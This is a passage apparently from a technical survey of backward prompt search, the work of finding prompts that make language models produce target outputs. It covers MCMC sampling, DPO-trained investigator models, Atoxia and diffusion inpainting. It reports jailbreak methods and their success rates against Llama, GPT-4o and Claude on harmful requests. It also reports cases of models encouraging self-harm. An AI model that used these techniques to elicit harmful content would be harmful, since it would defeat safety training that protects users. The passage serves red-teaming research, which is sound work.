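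*ASTPrompter* (2024) provides evidence of the same problem with harmful text. Low-perplexity prompts elicited unsafe content more often than high-perplexity ones, yet training an attacker model only to elicit toxicity raised the perplexity of its prompts. Both findings can be true because the average fluent prompt may work better than the average gibberish prompt, even though the most effective prompts an optimiser can find are gibberish.

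### A sampler that edits prompts

Finding the single prompt that minimises this sum would give a tester only one candidate. Nando Tezoh and colleagues instead sample from the posterior with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method for sampling from a distribution whose total is unknown. The algorithm wanders from prompt to prompt, and over a long run it visits each prompt in proportion to its posterior probability. It proceeds as follows:

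1. The reverse model writes a first question for the target answer.
2. The algorithm proposes a small edit. It replaces one or two tokens with probability 0.6, inserts a token with probability 0.2 and deletes one with probability 0.2.
3. It accepts the edit with a probability given by the formula below. Otherwise, it keeps the old question.
4. It repeats these steps many times and returns the last question.

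Let x be the current prompt, x′ the edited one, and Q(x′|x) the probability of proposing x′ from x. The acceptance probability is the smaller of 1 and

P(x′) P(y|x′) Q(x|x′) / [P(x) P(y|x) Q(x′|x)].

Computing this takes the model's probabilities but no gradients. P(y) would appear in both halves of the fraction, so it cancels.

Either a forward model or a reverse model can suggest new tokens. The forward model suggests a token based on the words to its left, while the reverse model uses the words to its right and the answer. Nando Tezoh and colleagues use forward suggestions for their main results.

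Suppose the target output is "Green cheese." and the current question is "What is the sun made of?" If the algorithm picks the fourth word, the forward model might suggest replacing "sun" with "moon".

| Probability | With "sun" | With "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| The word itself, after "What is the" | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| "made of?", after the word | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| "Green cheese.", as the answer | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

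The new question's prior probability as text is 0.6 times that of the old one, because (0.001 × 0.06) / (0.002 × 0.05) = 0.6. Its likelihood is ten times as high. The proposal probabilities contribute a factor of 2, since the forward model would suggest "sun" twice as often as "moon". The fraction is 0.6 × 10 × 2 = 12, which is greater than 1, so the algorithm always accepts the edit. If it later proposes changing "moon" back to "sun", the fraction is 1/12, so it accepts that change about 8% of the time.

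With these rates, the time the algorithm spends at each question is proportional to its posterior probability in the long run. The moon question is six times as probable as the sun question, so the algorithm should be there six times as often. When it is there, it is also twice as likely to propose the return edit as it is to propose the original edit when at the sun question. Return edits are therefore proposed twelve times as often overall, and accepting one in twelve makes moves equally frequent in both directions, which keeps the proportions stable.

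The probability of the new word given the words before it has no effect on the result, because the prior contains it and the proposal formula divides it out. This leaves 1.2 × 10 = 12, where 1.2 is the factor by which the new word raises the probability of "made of?" and 10 is the factor for the answer. The same cancellation occurs for forward insertions and deletions. An edit therefore succeeds if it makes the text after it, including the answer, more probable. But the forward model chooses the word using only the words before it. After "What is the" it might suggest "difference", and the algorithm would almost certainly reject "What is the difference made of?"

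### The test on trivia answers

Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested the sampler on the same 371 trivia answers as GCG, which came from a set called NQ-Open. The target was Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on other questions from the same set. They compared the sampler with three optimisers:

- GCG maximises only the likelihood of the answer.
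- GCG-Reg is GCG with the prior added to its objective.
- GD-PEZ adjusts a prompt as a list of continuous numbers and converts these to the nearest real tokens as it goes.

A judge model ranked one question from each method by how naturally it would elicit the target answer. The sampler won 329 of the 371 comparisons, against 23 for GD-PEZ, 13 for GCG and 6 for GCG-Reg. Most of the sampler's questions scored between 0.9 and 1 for grammar on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other methods' scores peaked between 0.4 and 0.5.

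The judge rated the questions without running them on the target. Its instructions gave most weight to relevance but also listed naturalness and non-English characters as criteria, which counted against gibberish. The instructions also named the four methods, so the comparison may not have been blind.

The advantage is smaller when measured by the target's own probabilities. The sampler's questions were the most fluent, but they made the answers slightly less probable than the original human questions did. GCG did better than both on this measure. Pfau and colleagues had found GCG weaker than reverse search, but their beam search selected prompts for likelihood, whereas Metropolis-Hastings gives up some likelihood for fluency. Their targets were also toxic statements rather than short trivia answers.

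Many of the sampled questions do not seem to produce the target answer. Nando Tezoh and colleagues print thirteen examples comparing the four methods, with an answer listed beside each prompt. The listed answer matches the target for only two of the sampler's questions, those for "Roger Federer" and "Sebastian Vettel", and for only two of GCG's prompts. For the target "Houston, Texas", the sampler returned a garbled question about where in a park a "center of gravity crowd" would gather, and the listed answer is "the park's central grassy area". Thirteen examples are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a prompt can score well on probability even when the model gives a different answer.

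Some of the targets were also very short, such as "seven", the number of seasons of the television series *Parks and Recreation*. Even a perfect sampler would rarely recover the original question from such a short answer, because many other questions have the same answer.

### The effect of the starting point

The sampler's 329 wins were partly due to its starting point. It began with a fluent question from the reverse model, while the optimisers in that comparison began with random tokens. When Nando Tezoh and colleagues gave the optimisers the same kind of start, all three produced more fluent prompts. GCG and GD-PEZ still fell far short of human questions, but GCG-Reg came close to the sampler on both fluency and the probability of the answer. A reverse model may therefore be most useful as a source of first guesses, whichever method then improves them.

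The prior still matters when the search starts from a good prompt. GCG and GCG-Reg search in the same way, but only GCG, which lacks the prior, went back to mostly gibberish. For the answer "Sebastian Vettel", it turned its starting question into a mixture of programming terms and the words "racing driver".

It is less clear how far the sampler moved from its first guesses. It accepted only about 2% of the proposed edits, so 1,000 proposals would change the question about 20 times. Nando Tezoh and colleagues attribute the low rate to the good start, because most edits to a question that is already among the most probable ones make it less probable. But a low rate can also mean that the sampler is exploring very slowly and is still near its starting point.

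The published examples give some reason to suspect this. For "Roger Federer", the sampler's final question begins "who won the world's", and so do the questions that GCG-Reg and GD-PEZ produced when they started from the reverse model's output. The methods search in very different ways, so these words probably came from the same first guess.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues show that runs with forward suggestions and runs with reverse suggestions settle at the same average −log P(x, y), which they take as evidence that the sampler works properly. However, both sets of runs started from the reverse model, so they could agree because neither moved far from where it started. Runs that reached the same value from random starts would be stronger evidence. Even then, equal averages would not prove that the runs had found the same range of prompts.

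Slow exploration would be a greater problem with harmful outputs, which this experiment did not include. A safety-trained model might refuse a plain request but comply when the same request is part of a long story. To get from one prompt to the other by editing one or two tokens at a time, the sampler would have to pass through many half-written stories. The algorithm would reject most of these because they are neither fluent nor effective. A tester could instead run the sampler from many different first guesses, but its coverage would then depend heavily on the reverse model.

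### Prompts from samples of the prior

Metropolis-Hastings runs the target model on every proposed edit. In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) avoid this with Posterior Prefix Tuning, which runs the model many times before the search and never during it. They developed the method in an artificial setting where Bayes' rule describes exactly what an ideally trained model does.

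Their simplest model is a small network trained on sequences of 0s and 1s. To create each training sequence, the researchers draw a coin with a random bias and flip it repeatedly. The best way to predict the next flip is to infer from the earlier ones which biases are likely and average their predictions. For a perfectly trained network,

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|k) P(k|x),

where k is the bias of the coin and the sum (strictly an integral) runs over all possible biases. The prior P(k) and the posterior P(k|x) in this method describe hidden coins, whereas those in *BayesPrompt* describe prompts.

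The right prompt makes the network predict as if the coin tends to produce the target output. Baker and colleagues chose a prior that favours strongly biased coins. Under this prior, a perfect network with no prompt gives the output 1111 a probability of 27%. The prompt 111111 is evidence that the coin probably favours 1s, so it raises the probability to 78%.

To find such prompts, Baker and colleagues first run the network 5,000 times without a prompt, generating 2,000 tokens each time. The share of 1s in each run shows the bias of one imagined coin, so the runs provide 5,000 samples from the prior. A utility function then scores how well each coin's outputs match the behaviour the tester is looking for.

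The search starts with a prompt described only by its length m and its share of 1s, a. A coin that lands on 1 with probability p receives the weight

[a p + (1 − a)(1 − p)]^m,

which is the average probability that it would produce such a prompt. For six 1s, a coin with p = 0.9 gets about 34 times the weight of a fair coin. The method gradually changes a to shift weight towards coins with high utility, and then converts the result into an actual string of 0s and 1s. Since the 5,000 samples do not depend on the target behaviour, a tester can reuse them for as many behaviours as desired.

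The preparation takes 10 million passes through the network. This is far more than necessary for six-token prompts, because checking every combination of the 64 possible prompts and 16 possible four-token outputs takes 1,024 passes, about a ten-thousandth as many. The savings could only matter for longer prompts, where checking every combination is impossible, and for testers with many target behaviours.

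Baker and colleagues compared the method with GCG on the coin network and on a second network, trained on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before it. The results were mixed, but on the second network the method was much better than GCG at making the outputs follow a chosen pattern. With six-token prompts, its choices mostly ranked between first and third of the 64 possible prompts, while GCG's average rank was between 5 and 16.

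In another task for the same network, the output had to be a valid bracket sequence, with 0 as the opening bracket and 1 as the closing one. With six-token prompts, a version of the method that calculates utilities exactly found the best prompt every time. With 50-token prompts, GCG's prompts produced valid sequences 61% of the time, compared with only about 2% for the new method's prompts.

Deployed language models are very different from these networks. Baker and colleagues tested only two symbols and outputs of four tokens, and they write that real transformers (the networks behind most language models) fit the theory "at best loosely". In the coin experiment, the hidden rule is a single number that anyone can find by counting 1s. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even a rule in which each token depends only on the previous one would need a table of 2.5 billion probabilities, and tokens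 in real text also depend on much earlier ones.

Baker and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's hidden rules may resemble personas, or characters it can adopt. On this view, a prompt that tells the chatbot to play a villain raises the posterior probability of the villain's way of speaking. Their method would then require samples of the personas that the chatbot adopts without a prompt, and the harmful ones may be rare. If a persona appears in one unprompted run in a million, 5,000 runs have only a 0.5% chance of including it, and reweighting the samples cannot recover a persona that is missing from them.

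## Training ordinary models to write prompts for a given output

An ordinary left-to-right language model can do backward search if it reads the output first and then writes the prompt, as the dialogue model of Zhang, Cheng and colleagues did. A developer can therefore fine-tune an existing chat model without using flipped text. Li and colleagues train such models, which they call investigators, to find prompts for one target model. Training takes a lot of compute, but the trained investigator can then write prompts for many different outputs with little compute. This is called amortised search, whereas GCG starts a new search for every output.

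### Learning from swapped pairs

The first stage of training uses the target model to produce its own examples:

1. The researchers take a large collection of prompts.
2. They run the target model on each prompt and record its reply, always choosing the most probable next token.
3. They swap each pair, so that the reply comes before the prompt.
4. They fine-tune the investigator to predict the prompt from the reply.

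For chatbots, Li and colleagues took 110,163 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They had removed near-duplicates because a few users had contributed many similar prompts. Both the target and the investigator were versions of Meta's Llama-3.1 8B.

Because the pairs come from the target model, the investigator can learn faults that a reverse model trained on web pages would miss. For example, it could learn that the museum chatbot responds oddly to mentions of Tuesday, if enough of the collected prompts include them.

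The investigator has much less to learn from when the target model rarely gives the output. Li and colleagues tested this on 574 harmful sentences from AdvBench, a test set that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. For each sentence, the investigator wrote 25 prompts, and the researchers kept the one that made the sentence most probable. After the first stage, only 2.6% of the sentences had a prompt that made Llama reproduce the sentence exactly.

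### Preference optimisation

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The investigator writes several prompts for an output y, and the target model computes P(y|x) for each. In every pair, the prompt with the higher probability is the winner, x_w, and the other is the loser, x_l. Training then maximises the average of

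log σ( β log [q(x_w|y) / q_ref(x_w|y)] − β log [q(x_l|y) / q_ref(x_l|y)] ).

Here q is the investigator, q_ref is a frozen copy of it from before the update, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, q and q_ref are identical and σ gives 0.5. If the investigator doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, σ rises to 0.8 when β is 1, but only to about 0.53 when β is 0.1. A small β therefore lets the investigator move further from its starting point before σ levels off near 1.

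This stage needs target outputs but no known prompts for them, so a tester can include sentences that the target model has never produced. This training raised the success rate on the harmful sentences from 2.6% to 98.8%. Li and colleagues repeated the procedure for up to 15 rounds, each time with new prompts from the improved investigator. Too many rounds could sharply reduce performance, as the investigator started to write gibberish.

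### Reward, diversity and fluency

Li and colleagues want prompts that work, differ from one another and read as ordinary text. Their objective has a term for each of these aims:

L = E[log P(y|x)] + β₁ E[−log q(x|y)] − β₂ E[−log P(x)].

E is the average over prompts that the investigator writes. The first term is the reward, which is high when the prompts make the output probable. The second is the investigator's entropy, which is high when the investigator spreads its probability over many prompts. The third penalises prompts to which the target model assigns low probability.

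If both weights are 1, the three terms combine into

L = E[log P(y|x) + log P(x) − log q(x|y)].

By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) P(x) equals P(x|y) P(y), so

L = log P(y) − E[log (q(x|y) / P(x|y))].

The last average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the investigator's distribution and the posterior. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Because log P(y) does not depend on the investigator, L is highest when the investigator samples prompts in proportion to their posterior probability.

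For other weights, the best possible investigator samples prompts in proportion to

[P(y|x) × P(x)^β₂]^(1/β₁).

The effect is easy to see in the museum's three prompts: the common question about the moon (A), the request to finish the old joke (B), and the gibberish (C).

| β₁ | β₂ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 33% | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | almost 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
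| 0.01 | 0.01 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | almost 0 | 76% | 24% |

Moderately small weights favour B, the natural prompt that works reliably, and very small ones favour gibberish. Li and colleagues used the weights in the last row in an experiment on web text, so they were not training that investigator to match the exact posterior.

DPO is also less closely tied to the posterior than the formula implies. Li and colleagues show that DPO approximately optimises their objective with equal weights, but their argument assumes that the reference model is the prior P(x). In their procedure, the reference model is the current investigator, which has already learned to guess the prompt from the output.

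### Repetition and the Frank-Wolfe iterations

DPO often led the investigator to rely on a single trick, writing "repeat after me" followed by the target output. This usually works because language models are good at copying.

The exact posterior would seldom contain these prompts when the output is long. Suppose a natural prompt has a prior of 10⁻¹⁰ and a likelihood of 10⁻⁶. A prompt that dictates the output has a likelihood of nearly 1, but it has to contain the whole unlikely sentence, so its prior might be 10⁻²⁶. With both weights at 1, the natural prompt is ten billion times as probable as the dictating prompt. With both at 0.1, the formula raises the likelihood to the tenth power, which makes the dictating prompt 10⁴⁴ times as probable as the natural one.

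To find other strategies, Li and colleagues train a series of investigators with a method based on the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, an optimisation procedure from 1956. The first investigator is the product of ordinary DPO. Each later one starts again from the supervised model and receives the reward

log P(y|x) − λ log q_prev(x|y),

where q_prev is the average of the earlier investigators and λ = β₁ − β₂. Prompts that the earlier investigators would probably have written lose reward.

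For example, suppose a repetition prompt has a log-likelihood of −0.1 and a log-probability of −5 under the earlier investigators, while a prompt about an old joke has −0.7 and −30. If λ is 0.1, the rewards are 0.4 and 2.3, so the joke prompt gets the higher reward even though it is less reliable. Gibberish is also improbable under the earlier investigators, and only the fluency term penalizes it. Several of the prompts that Li and colleagues print from later iterations trail off into repeated or misspelled words.

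The test of the whole procedure used 4,096 passages that Llama-3.1 8B had generated from the openings of web pages. One passage described the red panda's weight, range and family. As a prompt for it, the supervised investigator wrote an introduction to a zoo's red panda, while the DPO investigator copied most of the passage. A later investigator wrote a fact sheet about the animal, and another wrote a news report about its genetics.

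The scores in the table below are log-probabilities of the target passage, so values closer to zero are better. The best score uses only the most effective of several prompts for each passage.

| Investigator | Average score | Best score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| First iteration (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Second iteration | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
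| Third iteration | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Fourth iteration | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four iterations combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO made the prompts more effective but cut their entropy by more than half. The second investigator's prompts were the most varied and the least effective. The combination had the best score when only the top prompt counted, which suggests that different passages require different strategies. A longer run of nine iterations improved little after the fourth.

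### Success rates on harmful requests

Li and colleagues also used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. Their target output was an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is…". They added a judge model's score to the training reward so that the investigator could not succeed by eliciting the opening without the harmful content. The supervised investigator succeeded on 42% of the requests and the DPO investigator on 100%, though another table in the paper gives 98% for DPO, a difference of one request.

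They then tried the prompts on models that the investigator had not trained against, including GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2024). The last column shows the results when the supervised stage used UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations, instead of WildChat.

| Model tested | Exact sentences | Harmful requests | Harmful requests, UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
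| Llama-3.3 70B | 75.8% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, prompt as developer instruction | 10.6% | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, prompt as user message | 9.4% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 26% | 0% |

The two collections worked equally well on the original target, but transfer to other companies' models largely depended on WildChat. Li and colleagues ran this comparison because WildChat may contain attacks that people wrote. The investigator may have learned some of its transferable strategies from those attacks, in which case it was partly recombining known ones.

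The figures for Llama-3.1 8B also overstate how well the investigator would handle new targets, because the test items were unusually similar to the training data. Li and colleagues trained the investigator on 5,000 harmful examples that a language model wrote to imitate items from the test set. The grader for the 50 requests, which came from Chao and colleagues, also produces some false positives.

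Li and colleagues compare their results with those of GCG, which succeeded on 57% of the sentences and 56% of the requests, but the GCG figures come from attacks on Llama 2 with a different selection of test items. Another forward method, Adaptive Attacks, had also reached 100% on the requests, though the investigator's prompts were shorter, at no more than 128 tokens. Even an investigator with 1 billion parameters succeeded on 84% of the requests and all of the harmful sentences.

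### Behaviours described in words

When the target is a behaviour rather than an exact string, Li and colleagues specify it with a question about the reply and the desired answer. For example, the question might be "Does the reply support the claim that red capes anger bulls?" and the desired answer "yes". A verifier model then assigns a probability to that answer, given the reply.

Their method works in two stages. One investigator reads the description and writes a reply that would fit it. A second investigator reads this reply and writes a prompt that could lead to it. If the description concerns only the reply, the probabilities combine as

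P(x|description) = Σ P(x|y) P(y|description),

where the sum runs over all possible replies. The invented reply serves only as a guide. To score the prompt, the researchers run the target model on it and judge the actual reply.

Li and colleagues also tried training a single investigator to write the prompt directly from the description. It scored −1.13 with the verifier, the same as after supervised training alone. The two-stage method scored −0.70, slightly better than the −0.77 of the original prompts that produced the test replies. A concrete reply probably gives the second investigator much more information than a short description does.

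The hallucination experiments used 3,600 descriptions based on wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The target model was the chat version of Llama-3.1 8B, with 25 prompts per description. The first stage, supervised training, succeeded on 81.7% of the descriptions. DPO raised this to 83.7%, and the combined iterations raised it to 85.2%.

Using 25 prompts from each of three iterations raised the rate to 93%. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to the variety of strategies, but they do not report the rate for 75 prompts from a single investigator, which would also have been higher than the rate for 25.

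They also tried to elicit 3,804 descriptions of disordered behaviour taken from a psychiatric manual. The combined investigator succeeded on 80.7% of these, compared with 75.5% after supervised training.

### Prompts that contain the answer

These rates mean different things depending on how much of the behaviour is already in the prompt. The prompts that reproduce AdvBench's harmful sentences typically contain the sentence and tell the model to reply with it, so a rate of 98.8% mainly measures how often Llama copies unpleasant text when told to. That may matter to a developer who wants the model to refuse, but the reply gives the user nothing that was not already in the prompt. A reply to a harmful request, by contrast, can give the user instructions they did not have.

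Many of the psychiatric cases have the same problem. To elicit signs of hoarding, one investigator wrote a first-person account of someone unable to throw away old receipts, and asked the target to rewrite it from the perspective of a person who struggles to let go of things. The judge found the trait in the reply, but nearly all of it came from the prompt, so the reply is poor evidence that the target has such a tendency.

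The hallucination results are mixed. For the claim about bulls, the investigator wrote a question about which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the animal. Llama answered that the cape's movement and colour stimulate the bull to charge. This is a real factual error, because the question did not mention red. For the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a passage in the voice of somebody who had just been bitten, and Llama continued the story, which few readers would call a false belief.

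One remedy is to have the judge make this distinction. In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino (2026) tell their judge to give a lower score if the tester's messages directly instruct the model to show the behaviour. Their harmless control behaviour is bringing up goblins in an unrelated conversation. A request for a goblin story would score poorly under this rule.

With such a judge, repeatedly rewriting the messages to Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B raised the average score for encouraging self-harm only moderately, from 51.0% to 66.2%. Steering the model's sampled replies towards the behaviour raised it to 99.5%, without making the replies less probable under the unmodified model. Many of the failures in this case were rare replies to ordinary messages, which a search over prompts alone can easily miss.

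### Training on toxic answers with Atoxia

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Atoxia*, also train a model to go from an output to a prompt, but they skip the supervised stage. Their attacker, based on the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral, reads a toxic answer y and writes two things: a question x and an opening for the reply, o. The target model then continues from the opening. The attacker learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

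log P(y|x, o).

A penalty keeps the attacker close to its original version. The reward depends on the size of each probability, whereas DPO, as Li and colleagues apply it, depends only on which of two prompts did better.

Du and colleagues say that supervised training was impractical because no dataset contains toxic answers with matching questions and opening words for the answers. They add the opening because safety-trained models easily refuse a harmful question on its own. However, the opening also makes success harder to interpret, since the attacker has written part of the reply. A tester can use an opening only if the system lets the tester begin the model's answer, or if the model will follow an opening that appears in the prompt.

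Unlike Li and colleagues, Du and colleagues kept separate AdvBench items for testing. The table shows the success rates on those items with one attempt and with ten, measured by keywords in the reply. AdvPrompter, the closest competitor, trains a model to rewrite harmful requests. Its figures are for the version with a supervised warm start.

| Target model | Atoxia, 1 attempt | Atoxia, 10 attempts | AdvPrompter, 1 attempt | AdvPrompter, 10 attempts |
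|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 73.1% | 99.2% | 58.7% | 95.9% |
| Vicuna-7b | 82.7% | 92.3% | 35.6% | 85.6% |
| Llama 2 7b | 18.3% | 41.4% | 12.5% | 46.1% |

Atoxia did better than AdvPrompter on all three models with one attempt, but AdvPrompter did better on Llama 2 with ten. Keyword matching is a crude measure of success. For the attacker trained against Llama 3 and tested on GPT-4o, keyword matching gave a one-attempt success rate of 38.5%, while a GPT-4 judge gave 13.5%.

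With ten attempts, the attacker trained against Llama 2 succeeded on GPT-4o 61.5% of the time according to the GPT-4 judge, compared with 14.4% for AdvPrompter. The 61.5% rate is well above the 28% that Li and colleagues report for GPT-4o, but the test items, judges and numbers of attempts differ. The answer openings may also account for much of the gap.

### Propensity bounds for rare behaviours

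Several of Li's co-authors work at Transluce, a non-profit research lab that continued this work in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025). According to *3b1b Talent*, a set of company profiles from the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, Transluce used reinforcement learning to train investigator models to write realistic prompts for behaviours described in words. The targets were open-weight Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. Some ordinary-seeming prompts led models to encourage self-harm.

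With realistic prompts, the target may show the behaviour so rarely that the investigator gets a reward of zero for nearly every prompt. Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that Transluce solves this by sampling replies from a second model, the proposal model, and using them to calculate a smoother reward. This reward, which Transluce calls the propensity bound (PRBO), is a lower bound on how often and how strongly the target shows the behaviour.

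The standard way to derive a lower bound of this kind starts with a proposal model r that writes only replies showing the behaviour. Each reply y has a probability P(y|x) under the target model and r(y) under the proposal model. The average of P(y|x)/r(y) over the proposal's replies cannot exceed the probability of the behaviour, and the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. Therefore

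log P(behaviour|x) ≥ E[log P(y|x) − log r(y)],

where the average is over replies from the proposal model.

Suppose only two possible replies to a museum visitor's question mention green cheese. The chatbot gives the first with a probability of one in a million and the second with a probability of three in a million, so the true rate is four in a million. If the proposal model writes each reply half the time, the bound is about 3.5 in a million. If it writes the second reply three times as often as the first, as the chatbot does, the bound is exactly four in a million. If it writes only the first reply, the bound falls to one in a million.

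Suppose a small change to the question doubles both probabilities. A thousand ordinary samples would almost certainly contain no mention of green cheese before or after the change, but the bound would double. The investigator can therefore improve a prompt long before the behaviour appears in normal sampling.

A low bound cannot show that a prompt is safe, because the bound may be low only because the proposal model is poor. The calculation also requires the target's probabilities for particular replies. And since testers estimate the average from a limited number of replies, their estimate can be too high.

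*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) tries to estimate the rate itself. It creates the proposal by slightly changing the parameters of a copy of the target model until the copy shows the behaviour more often. The method penalises the copy for moving away from the original, because a few replies with very large ratios of P to r can ruin the estimate. Such errors are hard to detect, since a limited sample may not include the replies that cause them.

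### From single prompts to ordinary use

A developer cannot infer from a high rate for one prompt how often the behaviour will occur in use. Schwettmann acknowledges that Transluce's investigators learn which situations elicit a behaviour without measuring how likely those situations are in the real world. Developers with access to user data can measure how often the behaviour occurs in that data. Transluce is also building models that simulate users, and Xun and colleagues note that such models could supply a realistic prior for sampling pairs of prompts and replies.

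*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often severe behaviour occurs under a fixed distribution of prompts. The method, RARETRAP, worked on ten open-weight models and on commercial ones available only through an interface. Its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling wherever both were possible, but their accuracy for much rarer behaviour is untested. The estimates also apply only to the chosen distribution, which may not resemble what users type.

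*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for whole categories of user queries that lead a model to violate its developer's description of how it should behave. It argues that a category, unlike an optimised string, can be broad enough to include queries that occur in real use.

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) is Transluce's largest published collection of such failures. It catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour in six open-weight models, with over 175,000 transcripts. In one of the milder entries, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English prompt about an overcrowded lifeboat. The researchers grouped similar prompts into patterns and sampled many replies to estimate how often each behaviour occurred, which ranged from 1% of replies to nearly all of them.

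They found the prompts by two methods. One used access to the model's internals to evolve prompts towards a behaviour, and the other generated and tested many prompts. Both search forward from prompts to outputs, so the catalogue shows how much a tester can find without inferring prompts from outputs.

A judge model scored the replies by answering a list of yes-or-no questions. The searches often exploited gaps in these questions. For example, an early version counted advice to apply ice to the skin as encouragement of self-harm. Chowdhury and colleagues had people review the transcripts the searches found, and revised the questions until the judge consistently agreed with the reviewers. An investigator trained against a fixed judge could learn to exploit similar gaps, and would then do so for every new behaviour it was given.

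## Filling in the prompt with a diffusion language model

An investigator has to learn from pairs of prompts and replies before it can write prompts. A diffusion language model doesn't need this extra training, because it has already learned to fill in missing words anywhere in a text, including the words before an answer. The tester gives it the target output with a blank where the prompt should be, and the model fills it in.

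### Masked diffusion

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to remove noise that has been gradually added to a picture. In masked diffusion language models, the noise is masks that hide words, and the model learns to fill in the hidden words. One example is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. It performs about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B on many standard tests.

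Each training step works as follows:

1. The training program takes a text and picks a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1.
2. It replaces each token with a mask with probability t.
3. The network reads the tokens that are still visible, on both sides of every gap, and predicts all the hidden ones.
4. The program adjusts the network to make the true tokens more probable.

The loss is

L = −E[ (1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens) ],

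where the sum runs over the hidden tokens. At a rate of 0.1, only about a tenth of the tokens contribute, and the factor 1/t makes up for this by giving each of them ten times the weight.

The loss is an upper bound on the text's average negative log-probability under the model, so lowering it tends to make real text more probable. A forward model computes a text's probability exactly in one pass, whereas a diffusion model can only estimate a bound on it. Nie and colleagues needed about 128 random maskings for a stable estimate. This makes diffusion models less convenient than forward models for scoring a given prompt.

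To generate an answer, LLaDA starts with every token of the answer masked. It predicts them all, keeps some of the predictions (usually the ones with the highest probability), masks the rest again and repeats. It can therefore fill in the words in any order.

The repetition is necessary because the model predicts each hidden word separately. The language from the chapter on reverse models has only three texts: "green tea" half the time, and "green cheese" and "blue cheese" a quarter of the time each. A model that fills in both words at once picks "blue" with probability 1/4 and "tea" with probability 1/2, so one text in eight will be "blue tea", which doesn't exist in the language. A model that fills in "blue" first and then predicts the second word from it will always choose "cheese".

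### One model for every direction

In this small language, a diffusion model learns to predict the second word from the first and the first from the second. Given "cheese", it assigns "green" a probability of 1/2, as a perfect reverse model would. Nie and colleagues point out that the masked loss is equivalent to the average loss over all possible orders of predicting the tokens one by one, including left to right and right to left.

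The model therefore learns the joint distribution P(x, y) of prompts and replies. A tester can fix the prompt and sample a reply, or fix the reply and sample a prompt from

P(x|y) = P(x, y) / P(y).

Nie and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that masked diffusion, which learns to predict tokens in every order, needs 16 times as much computation as forward training to reach the same likelihood. They object that the likelihood figure for diffusion is only a bound, and that likelihood is an indirect measure of how well a model performs on tasks.

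They also tested recall in both directions, using 496 pairs of neighbouring lines from famous Chinese poems. Each model received one line and had to produce the next or the previous one.

| Model | Previous line | Next line |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B Instruct | 42.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 38.0 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4o | 34.3 | 82.7 |

LLaDA did best at going backwards, though only by a few points, and it was much worse than the other two at going forwards.

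Random masking may not fully explain this balance. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) note in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that a model trained on "A is B" learns to fill the gap in "[mask] is B" but is not trained on "B is [mask]", where the answer is also A. They prove that a one-layer network stores the link between A and B independently of their positions, which affect only how strongly the network uses it. Training on one order can therefore help with the other. Experiments on LLaDA and a similar model, Dream, were consistent with this theory.

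Backward search depends less on this kind of transfer. Questions usually come before their answers in the training text, so the model has been trained directly to fill a gap that comes before a visible answer.

### Holding the response fixed

The 2026 revision of *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, by Lüdke and colleagues, turns this ability into a search method called inpainting. The name comes from image editing, where it means filling in a missing part of a picture. The tester places a row of masks in front of the target output, and the diffusion model fills them in over several steps without changing the output.

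If the output is "Green cheese.", the model might first fill in "moon" and a question mark, and then add "What is the" before "moon" and "made of" after it. A reverse model would have to work leftwards from the question mark.

The main experiments used LLaDA-MoE (Zhu, You and colleagues, 2025) as the surrogate model. It has 7 billion parameters but uses only 1.4 billion of them for any one token, and it was trained on about 20 trillion tokens. Lüdke and colleagues used it without further training. The target model only answers the finished prompts, and a judge model then scores its replies. Because the prompts are written without the target model, the same batch can be used on many targets. Lüdke and colleagues report higher success rates than forward methods, with less compute.

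### The guarantee

Lüdke and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the chance of success. They compare both the surrogate and the target to a reference distribution q over prompts and replies, which one can think of as the text both models learned from.

The judge gives every reply a score between 0 and 1. Let r_f(x) be the average score of the target's replies to prompt x, and r_q(x) the average score of replies drawn from the reference. A prompt succeeds if r_f(x) is at least a threshold τ.

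The proof measures closeness by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It makes two assumptions:

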